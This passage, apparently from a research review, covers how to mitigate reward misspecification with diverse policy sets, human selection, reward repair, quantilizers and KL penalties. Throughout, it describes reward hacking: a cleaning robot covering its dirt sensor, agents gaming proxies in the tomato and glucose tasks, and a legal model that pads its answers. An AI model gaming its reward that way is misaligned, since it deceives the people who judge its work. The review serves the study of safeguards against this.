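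SMERL's fixed estimate of v* could also help when cheating is possible. If the preliminary agent never discovers that it can cover the sensor, the threshold stays near 0.9 and honest policies remain eligible for the bonus. With DOMiNO, the threshold would rise to 9 as soon as the reference policy learned to cheat. But SMERL gives the full task reward to every policy, and policies that cheat in recognizably different ways get the same bonus as honest ones, so training would favour a set of cheating policies if it found them.

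### From every near-optimal policy to a handful

Kumar and colleagues prove that SMERL's objective solves the original problem when there are at least as many learned policies as near-optimal deterministic ones. There can be very many near-optimal policies. For example, a grid with 20 squares and four possible moves from each has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies. If one in a million were near-optimal, the guarantee would require about 1.1 million learned policies, whereas the main experiments used five. Kumar and colleagues say that when there are fewer policies than the proof requires, some measure of distance between trajectories is needed to compare one choice of policies with another.

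In the cleaning robot example, a small change in that measure can greatly lower the best true value in the set. Suppose the set holds only the fast policy and whichever alternative is farther from it. The careful policy is 0.614 away and the quiet one is 0.610 away, so the set keeps the careful policy, and its best true value is 0.57. If the designer had measured noise in units that made every reading 10% larger, the quiet policy would be farther away, and the best true value in the set would be 0.15. Both alternatives qualify at α = 0.9 with either choice of units.

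Adding more policies does not always help. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analysed methods that maximize the mutual information between policies and the states they visit. Each policy these methods learn is optimal for some reward. But except in special cases, they learn at most as many distinct policies as there are states, while there may be exponentially many optimal policies to cover.

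The limit comes from a counting argument. At the optimum, the state distributions of all the policies in use are equally far from their average. With S states, the average has S − 1 free coordinates, because its probabilities sum to 1, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to S. Each policy adds one equation, so S policies determine all the unknowns, and another policy could satisfy the same conditions only by coincidence. On the 20-square grid, a method of this kind would learn at most 20 distinct policies, and any more would be duplicates. In one of the three-state examples, it learned only two.

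Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that picking the best of the learned policies will be suboptimal for a large number of rewards. They did not include a task reward or a minimum score, but their argument should still apply if the proxy depends only on the state. The achievable state distributions form a polytope, and a minimum score makes a flat cut through it, so what remains is still a polytope. Their conclusion does not apply directly to DOMiNO, which uses a different measure of diversity.

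Another approach accepts that the set will be incomplete but limits how far any policy can be from its nearest stored neighbour. Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022), in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, require that for every policy π there is a stored policy π′ with

sum over (s, a) of μ(s, a)² / μ′(s, a) ≤ σ

where μ and μ′ are the occupancies of π and π′. The sum equals 1 if the two are identical and grows as they diverge. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the stored policy's value per step then falls short of the original's by at most √(σ − 1) times the standard deviation of the reward across the states and actions the stored policy visits. With σ = 1.01, the loss is at most a tenth of that standard deviation. This holds for any reward on the recorded states and actions, so it needs no list of features.

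Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Mutti and colleagues instead set up a game in which one player places a fixed number of policies and the other looks for a policy far from all of them. They increase the number until even the farthest policy is close enough. They demonstrated the method only in simple environments. Their method covers the whole policy space, and a designer who needed only near-optimal policies would have fewer to cover.

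### How the condition applies to different reward errors

A misweighted proxy is the most favourable case, because a small error in the weights can cost the good policy only a little proxy value. Let w_p and w_t be the proxy and true weights, and let ψ_p and ψ_t be the successor features of the best policy under each. The good policy's shortfall on the proxy is

w_p · (ψ_p − ψ_t) = (w_p − w_t) · (ψ_p − ψ_t) − w_t · (ψ_t − ψ_p)

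The last term is the true value gained by switching to the good policy. It cannot be negative, so the shortfall is at most the weight error multiplied by the difference in features. For the fast and careful policies, this limit is 0.65. Subtracting the true gain of 0.57 gives the actual shortfall of 0.08.

A designer could use this limit to choose ε. If noise and damage each range from 0 to 1, and their weights are wrong by at most 0.05 and 0.1, a margin of 0.15 always admits the truly best policy. With errors ten times larger, as in the example, the margin must be 1.5, which exceeds the best proxy value and so excludes nothing useful. The limit is therefore informative only when the weights are nearly right. When Pan and colleagues enlarged the networks, the true reward fell under only one misweighted proxy, which underpenalized lane changes. It did not fall under those that underweighted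 acceleration, health costs or smooth movement in Riverraid, although longer training on the Riverraid proxy eventually lowered it.

Ontological errors, where the proxy measures a different quantity from the intended one, have no comparable limit. In the merging example, letting a car merge slows the highway only a little, so a policy that merges may have nearly the best average speed. The covered sensor is also an ontological error, since the proxy measures sensed dirt instead of real dirt, but its critical α is about 0.09. The designer therefore can't set the threshold from the type of error alone.

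Two of Pan and colleagues' results suggest that policies with a higher true reward can come close to the best proxy reward. In a traffic test, they rounded the controlled cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. An agent with fine control could still choose the coarser accelerations, so a policy with a higher true reward would probably have qualified for the near-optimal set even at a high α. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy ignored political cost, giving the agent more test results left its proxy reward about the same and slightly reduced the true reward.

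Laidlaw and colleagues report how much true reward was at stake in their versions of two of these environments.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The gaps are large, but these are all true rewards. One would also need the proxy value of the policy in the last column to tell whether a near-optimal set would contain it. Experiments of this kind could easily record that value, since they already have the trained policy and the proxy.

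With a scope error, the proxy measures only part of the area or time that matters. If good behaviour outside that part does not reduce performance inside it, the good policy ties for the best proxy value and qualifies even at α = 1. But if a city monitors only its highways, a policy may raise highway speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets. The good policy lacks that gain, so the critical α depends on how large the gain is. If the diversity features also cover only the highways, training does not encourage policies that differ on local streets, even if the threshold admits them.

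### SMERL's experiments

Kumar and colleagues define altered tasks that may have different rewards, but none of their experiments changed the reward. In a simple navigation task, SMERL learned six policies that took different paths to the same goal, while ordinary training produced nearly straight paths. In the main tests, a simulated cheetah had to reach a goal, and a simulated walker and hopper had to move at a target speed. For each, the researchers trained five policies with c = 10 and ε equal to 10% of the return achieved by ordinary training.

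The researchers then altered the environment by placing an obstacle in the agent's path, pushing on a joint for a few steps, or disabling some motors for up to 100 steps. On each altered task, the agent ran every policy once and kept the one with the highest reward. They measured that policy over five more runs and averaged the results over three training seeds.

SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training in all nine combinations of body and alteration, whether ordinary training produced one policy or five. A method that summed the task and diversity rewards without a threshold did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed, and somewhat better when the walker met an obstacle. Under the largest alterations, every method failed on most of the tasks.

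The scores of individual policies from one training run show where the gains came from. The cheetah's scores are negative because its reward is minus its distance from the goal.

| Task | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no force | 663.9 | 658.0 | 612.6 | 630.0 | 630.8 |
| Hopper, force 90 | 191.0 | 547.1 | 632.8 | 605.4 | 635.2 |
| Cheetah, no force | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
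| Cheetah, force 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| Cheetah, force 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

The hopper results largely fit the theory. Its fifth policy scored 5% below the first in training, but more than three times as high as the first under a strong push. The cheetah results fit less well. Its third policy scored best at a force of 500 but worst in training, where it was far more than 10% below the best of the five. SMERL withholds the diversity bonus from such a policy but keeps it in the set, so the guarantee probably did not cover the policy that helped most here.

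These results show that a policy with a slightly lower training score can be much better after the environment changes. However, as in DOMiNO's adaptation test, the experiments used the original reward both to choose a policy and to measure success. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness of their method depends on how well the task reward matches what people want.

They also tested how the results depended on ε. In theory, a wider margin protects against more tasks because more policies qualify. In the cheetah experiments, however, a margin of 10% of the return gave more robust policies than wider margins did, although this comparison used a single training seed. One likely reason is that five policies had to cover a wider range of behaviour as the margin grew. Lowering α to admit a good policy could therefore make training less likely to find it, unless the designer also trains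 more policies.

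## Choosing a policy after training

Choosing the policy in the set that scores highest on the proxy reward gives the same policy that ordinary training would have produced. The set therefore protects the cleaning robot's owner only if someone chooses using information that the proxy lacks.

That information can be much cruder than a correct reward. Training needs a score for every step, often millions of them, which rules out any measure that is slow, expensive or hard to turn into a formula. Choosing among the robot's fast, quiet and careful policies takes only enough information to tell the three apart. A person's opinion after watching the robot for an afternoon might be enough, or a count of broken cups after a week.

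### Watching the policies

An engineer who wants a robot to walk in a particular way often can't tell in advance which reward will produce that walk. Engineers usually train on a first guess, watch the result, adjust the reward and train again. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that each round of training should produce several gaits for the engineer to choose from. The engineer then only has to recognize the right gait, without describing it in a formula. Zahavy and colleagues did not test this with engineers.

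*Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019) proposes showing a medical expert several distinct treatment policies that work about equally well. One policy might give several small doses of a drug and another a single large dose. A doctor who knows that a patient forgets pills then has a reason to prefer the single dose, even if the reward doesn't account for forgetting.

Their method trains policies one after another. Each new policy maximizes its value plus a bonus for differing from the most similar earlier policy. They measure this difference by comparing the states visited and actions taken in sampled runs of the two policies. On simple navigation tasks, two or four policies trained this way found all the intended solutions. Independent training needed many more policies to find a similar variety, so a person would have had to look through more near-duplicates.

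Masood and Doshi-Velez also applied the method to records of 9,860 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Every 30 minutes, a policy chose one of six doses of fluids and one of six doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), for a total of 36 possible actions. They could not try new policies on patients, so they estimated each policy's value by giving more weight to recorded stays that matched its decisions. The four learned policies had estimated values of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians' decisions.

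The four policies treated patients differently. One nearly always gave a low dose of vasopressors with a medium dose of fluids, while two others were more likely to use medium and high doses of vasopressors. Masood and Doshi-Velez conclude that clinicians should review the policies because estimated value cannot distinguish between them, but they did not run such a review. Clinicians would also have had less evidence than the engineer, who can see whether a robot walks well. They could judge whether the recommended doses look sensible or reckless, but could not tell from the doses whether the patient recovers.

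This experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a wrong reward. During training, the researchers favoured policies that made the recorded treatments likely, and they used the reward only afterwards, to estimate the policies' values. An error in the reward would therefore have distorted the estimates but left the policies unchanged.

### Scoring trial runs by outcomes

An owner can also run each policy a few times and measure what happens. DOMiNO's adaptation test chose policies this way but scored the trials with the original reward. If that reward is wrong, the owner needs another way to score them. For the cleaning robot, the owner could weigh the dust bag, put a sound meter in the hall and list any damage. These measurements would be impractical for millions of training steps but easy for 30 trial runs.

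A few trials are enough when the policies differ greatly, but because of sampling error, close comparisons take far more. In one case in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), researchers would need 500 trials to be confident that one robot policy succeeded more often than another, about ten times as many as is usual in the field. If two policies each succeed about 75% of the time and an owner runs each 50 times, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 500 runs of each, the standard error is still almost 3 points.

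An owner who only wants a good policy can often stop running trials much earlier than a researcher who wants to prove which policy is better. If two policies have almost the same true value, choosing the worse one makes almost no difference. This reasoning assumes that the trials measure everything that matters, which is doubtful when harms are rare.

### Asking about the reward

A person can also answer questions about the reward instead of judging policies, and a computer can then work out which policy to use. Regan and Boutilier start with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. They then ask questions such as "Is this reward at least 0.5?" If the reward was known to lie between 0 and 1, a yes raises the lower bound to 0.5, and a no reduces the upper bound to 0.5.

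People are poor at putting numbers on their preferences, so the question can be posed as a gamble. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The person chooses between getting the outcome in question for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the worst otherwise. If they prefer the certain outcome, it is worth at least 0.5 to them.

The number of questions depends on how well the computer picks them. At each stage it finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and the rival policy that would beat it by the most under some reward that is still possible. It then asks about the reward with the largest value of

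(width of the remaining range) × (how often either policy collects that reward)

A reward that neither policy ever collects cannot affect the regret between them, so the computer doesn't ask about it.

In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the method found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average and a provably optimal one in fewer than 100. By then, the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of what it had been at the start, so the method didn't need to resolve most of the uncertainty about the reward. In their server problem, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

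With a stored set of policies, even fewer questions may be needed. For the household robot, asking whether a breakage outweighs 0.19 of a cleaned room is enough to choose between A and B. With one unknown weight and n policies, each best over its own range of weights, a person can find the right policy by answering about log₂ n questions. With more unknown weights, the set can be much larger. Eight-dimensional rewards have an average of 6,116 nondominated policies, and identifying the right one takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers, even if each answer halves the candidates.

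People may do worse than these counts suggest, because Regan and Boutilier generated the answers from the true reward, so every answer was correct. A single wrong answer could exclude the true reward from the possible range, and the proof of optimality would then no longer apply to it. They also warn that people confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. For example, someone might rate standing by the china cabinet highly because a careful robot goes there first, and a robot trained on that answer might just stay there.

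Comparing whole policies avoids this confusion, but Regan and Boutilier consider it cognitively demanding. They suggest summarizing each policy by how often the relevant events happen. When the features count events, successor features already provide such a summary. An owner could read that one policy removes 8% less dirt than another and breaks nothing, without watching any runs. But the summary leaves out anything that isn't a feature, such as a smell of burning.

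### Correcting the reward and retraining

The same human effort could go into fixing the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a neural network that raises or lowers the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The method, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

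1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from that policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller.
3. Pair each run of one policy with each run of the other, and ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust g so that the repaired reward agrees with the answers.

When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, g could raise the reward for the better run or lower it for the worse one. The method tends to lower it, because reward hacking usually happens when a reward function gives bad behaviour too much reward. It also keeps g close to zero on pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. Both tendencies weaken as the answers accumulate, so the method can still correct a proxy that gives good behaviour too little reward.

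Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with a faulty proxy reward. The tasks all appeared in earlier work on reward hacking by Pan and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Runs from each policy, per round | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | Pays for standing in the sprinkler | 19 | 361 |
| Traffic | Pays for average speed | 19 | 361 |
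| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than any competing method, except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, reward repair matched or beat every competitor on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policy on each. This is direct evidence about a wrong reward, since the researchers trained on the proxy and measured success by the true reward. But a computer gave all the answers, using the true reward with some random error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say collecting so many answers from experts would have been too expensive.

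The answers also had to be fairly accurate. In the tomato world, the policies got worse when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. The method also failed there when it started from a random reward instead of a flawed but informative one.

Reward repair has one clear advantage over choosing from a set because it can produce a policy nobody has trained. If every policy in the set covers its sensor, a person can only reject them all, but a repaired reward could lead to one that cleans. People can also use the repaired reward to train new policies later, although in the glucose task much longer training eventually made them worse.

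When a person chooses among trained policies, nobody has to infer a reward from the person's answers. One competing method in the tomato world learned a reward entirely from comparisons. In many of its 1,800 comparisons, the run that visited more tomatoes was better, so the method learned to reward standing on any tomato square. The comparisons were reasonable, but the inferred reward was wrong, and the robot trained on it stayed on one tomato. A person choosing among trained policies would have seen the robot standing still and picked another policy.

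Looking through a small set of policies may take about as much viewing time as repairing the reward. Ten runs from each of five policies is 50 runs, while one round of repair in the tomato world uses 38. Each further round adds runs and requires training again, so it seems sensible to look through the set first and repair the reward only if no policy in it is acceptable.

The two approaches might also work together. Another competing method corrected the proxy using only runs from its own policies. Those policies kept returning to the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the method never learned about the other tomatoes. Reward repair avoided this by comparing each new policy with the reference policy, and even an untrained reference policy worked about as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the reference policy to behave differently than to behave well.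 A diverse set could supply such comparisons, but they did not test one.

### How reliably people choose

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) ran the closest test of people choosing among policies trained on different rewards. They trained six policies to collect coloured balls in a grid while avoiding lava, each with different reward weights on the balls and the lava. They told 280 online participants how the game scored each event, so everyone knew the true reward.

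Each participant watched a policy play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The computer then searched similar stored policies for the one that matched the most corrections, and in most groups the participant decided whether to switch to it. In a group where the switch was automatic, the new policy was better in 65% of comparisons, averaged over 18 boards. The corrections therefore helped with selection but often led to a worse policy.

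How well people caught these mistakes depended on which board they saw. Some compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

| Correct choices | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| New policy better, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| New policy worse, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

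With the same board, people recognized a harmful change less than half the time. Solomon and colleagues think many participants assumed that their feedback had helped. People who saw the most revealing boards ended with policies that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 when every switch was automatic.

Asking more people would not fix a misleading demonstration. The majority of nine independent judges would be right 93% of the time if each judge were right 72.7% of the time, but only 31% of the time if each were right 42% of the time.

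A designer with a wrong reward cannot copy the successful condition exactly, because Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the most revealing board. They mention earlier work that shows situations where two policies act differently, and finding these requires no reward. That seems the better approach for choosing from a set, although it may show many differences that nobody cares about.

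Comparisons also take up a lot of people's time. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies for a robot arm. The evaluators chose their own tasks and did not know which two policies they were testing. They made 612 comparisons, about 29 for each possible pair. The resulting ranking was closer to the one from exhaustive testing than a conventional evaluation's ranking was. At the same rate, testing every pair in a set of ten policies would take about 1,300 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only nine, but one mistake can eliminate the best policy.

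The ranking also depends on the tasks. Atreya and colleagues note that a specialized policy may be best on some tasks but worse overall, so they allow for this when combining results. An owner should therefore test policies on the jobs the robot will do.

People may use their time better by comparing many behaviours at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning practitioners had 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing groups of behaviours and one for comparing pairs. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned 60.9% more reward on average than those trained on pairs and did better in seven of ten sessions, but the sample was too small for statistical significance. The practitioners were training a reward, but someone choosing from a large set of policies could use a similar display.

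Studies with real people usually ask far fewer questions than simulated ones. *CRED* (2026) asked 25 people six preference questions per task to infer a robot's reward, and limited the number of methods it compared to avoid tiring them. Six answers might be enough to choose from a small set of policies, but the smallest round of reward repair used 361.

### Harms that viewers miss

Suppose one of the cleaning robot's policies knocks over a lamp and starts a fire in 1% of runs. If a fire does as much harm as 100 clean floors do good, this risk lowers the policy's average value by one clean floor, which is more than any of the robot's policies is worth. Someone who watches ten runs has a 90% chance of seeing no fire. They would need to watch 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and checking ten policies this thoroughly would take almost 3,000 runs.

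Staging the dangerous situation makes this much easier. If the owner puts a lamp in the robot's path and the careless policy knocks it over one time in five, 14 runs give the same 95% chance of seeing the accident. But the owner must already suspect that the robot might knock over lamps. A simulator can run thousands of trials unattended and show a person only the unusual ones, provided that it models falling lamps realistically.

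Other harms happen in plain view but look like success. A robot that sweeps dirt under a rug leaves the floor looking as clean as one that removes it. In the tomato world, a person who saw only what the robot perceives would think that standing in the sprinkler watered every tomato. Watching for longer doesn't help, so someone has to lift the rug or check the soil.

Viewers' satisfaction with demonstrations is a poor guide to whether they can spot harmful changes. In a study by Solomon and colleagues, participants who saw the same board were much worse at spotting these changes than those who saw the most revealing board, but their average satisfaction score was 4.98, compared with 4.90 for the most revealing board.

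### When people disagree

Three people share the cleaning robot. Ana cares only about dirt, Ben mostly about noise and Carla about dirt and damage. Their true rewards subtract different amounts for noise and damage, which gives these values:

| Person | Weight on noise | Weight on damage | Fast | Quiet | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
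| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Two of the three voters prefer the fast policy to the quiet one, two prefer the quiet policy to the careful one, and two prefer the careful policy to the fast one. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the winner of a knockout tournament depends on which policies meet first. The careful policy wins if fast and quiet meet first, and the quiet policy wins if careful and fast meet first.

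More comparisons will not resolve this disagreement, because nobody has made a mistake. The careful policy has the highest total value across the three people, at 2.06. The quiet policy has the highest minimum, giving everyone at least 0.25. If the three had separate robots, each could choose a different policy from the set, but to share one robot they first have to agree on how to weigh their interests against one another.

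## Overoptimizing one policy and overoptimizing the choice among many

Even when everyone agrees on what they want, a set of policies is worth the extra effort only if it does better than a single policy optimized less strongly. Training on a proxy reward often improves a policy before making it worse, so stopping early might give much of the same protection. A set also adds a risk, because picking its highest-scoring policy further optimizes the proxy.

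### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by this larger model. They then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

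With both methods the true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = a/b. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000.

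Random error in the proxy explains part of this. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for true reward and for noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy is a rise in the true reward. But the true reward never falls in this model. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as error that is larger for the unusual answers that strong optimization finds.

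More data delays overoptimization, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among answers, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Their experiments fitted a gain that grows with √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies that quantity by only 1.4.

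The curve doesn't always have a visible peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. By contrast, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays correct. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimization finds.

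Correcting the proxy during training may delay overoptimization only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, and training overoptimized it within 200 steps of every update. A designer who can't measure the true reward has to guess when it peaks and training should stop.

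### Three possible benefits of a set

A policy picked from a near-optimal set may turn out better than the policy that maximizes the proxy because it stops short of the proxy's maximum, because the set contains policies that behave differently, or because someone chose it using information missing from the proxy. The first explanation doesn't support using a diverse set, since a single policy can also stop short of the maximum.

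A comparison of four options would separate these effects. For example, the cleaning robot with the dirt sensor has fast, quiet and careful policies. Suppose a version of the fast policy from partway through training removes 0.96 units of dirt, the average for the set, with a noise level of 0.7 and damage of 0.55.

| What the owner runs | True value | Gain over the row above | Source of the gain |
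|---|---|---|---|
| The fast policy, fully trained on the proxy | 0 | | |
| One policy, stopped at the set's average proxy value | 0.06 | 0.06 | Stopping short |
| A random policy from the set | 0.24 | 0.18 | Different policies |
| The policy that a well-informed judge picks | 0.57 | 0.33 | New information |

These gains depend heavily on what the set contains. If a diversity objective adds the policy that makes as much noise and damage as possible, random choice earns only 0.055, about the same as stopping early. In that case, the set helps only if someone chooses well from it.

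A careful experiment would also let the judge choose among several policies trained with early stopping but no diversity reward. DOMiNO's adaptation test included a similar control but used a correct reward. None of the tests of SMERL, DOMiNO or ROSA made all four comparisons with a faulty proxy, so the size of each effect under a wrong reward is unknown.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer relies on random choice alone for protection. It needs a base distribution of actions that people already consider acceptable, such as a record of how human cleaners work. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, giving common actions more weight than rare ones. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for the method. It illustrates the problem with a system that tries to make money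 on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* how quantilization guarantees a limit on harm. A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the proxy omits only harms, and the base distribution causes an average harm of k, the quantilizer causes an average harm of at most k/q. With q = 0.1, it does at most ten times as much unmeasured harm, on average, as the people it imitates.

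Quantilizing works well against the covered sensor. Suppose the people who operate the robot cover its sensor in one run out of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cover it in 1% of runs, even though covering it scores ten times as much as cleaning. A near-optimal set with α = 0.9 contains only policies that cheat, because its threshold is 90% of the highest score. The quantilizer's threshold depends on rank among familiar actions, so one enormous score hardly moves it.

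The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to picking at random from a diverse set. With ten policies, each has a 10% chance of being picked, even one whose behaviour people would show only once in a million runs. A diversity objective makes this worse because it rewards unusual policies.

The guarantee also fails if the proxy can omit benefits as well as harms. Carey shows that when the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. When the omitted harm has a limit but the omitted benefit does not, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

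Carey's experiments varied the reward. Each of three simulated tasks had a faulty proxy and a base distribution of recorded human play:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy paid for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly.
- In Hopper, it paid for leaning forward instead of for moving forward and staying up.
- In Video Pinball, it paid for the game score and ignored a trick of trapping the ball, which the true reward penalized.

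In all three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that optimized the proxy. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. It therefore seems that most of the protection came from imitating people and that ranking by the proxy added little. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

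*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the questions of where a trusted base distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable risk. Taking more risk seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. The designer of a near-optimal set has a similar difficulty choosing α.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

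Another way to stop short is to penalize a policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the base policy, and their theory assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations it visits. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. It is the average of μ/μ_base over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

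Suppose r is 0.8. If χ² is 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the policy moves further from the base policy, to χ² = 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.6 to guarantee any true gain. The guarantee does not apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. They compared it with a penalty on changes in action probabilities, which is closer to the usual practice for language models. The table gives true rewards, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

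| Environment | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose task shows why occupancy matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This change barely increases a penalty based on actions but clearly increases one based on occupancy.

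These experiments are direct evidence about a wrong reward because the researchers trained each policy on a faulty proxy and scored it by the true reward. However, the table shows each method at its best penalty strength, and the researchers used the true reward to identify that strength, which a designer could not do.

Penalties help mainly by limiting how far the policy is optimized. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as ending training early. Staying near the base policy can also limit improvement. In the pandemic results, training with the occupancy penalty improved the true reward by about 1, while training on the true reward improved it by almost 10. A diverse set doesn't have to stay near a base policy, so it could contain a good policy much farther away, if that policy scores highly enough on the proxy.

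### Choosing the best of many candidates

Picking one policy from a set of n with an imperfect evaluator is a form of best-of-n sampling. The policy with the highest score is likely to be good, but the evaluator is also likely to overrate it. Suppose ten policies have true values with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the evaluator's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. If both follow normal distributions, the winner scores about 0.22 above the average, and only half of that comes from a higher true value.

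In this simple case, adding candidates still helps on average, but recent work with robots shows that it can also do harm. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence over the next five steps and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

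The researchers made three deliberately faulty versions of the simulator. One added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, one made the simulated arm respond too weakly, and one made it respond too strongly. The results below cover 60 tasks, and those for the faulty simulator cover all three errors.

| | 1 candidate | 75 candidates, faulty simulator | 75 candidates, accurate simulator |
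|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Selecting policies with a faulty simulator was therefore better than not selecting at all. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

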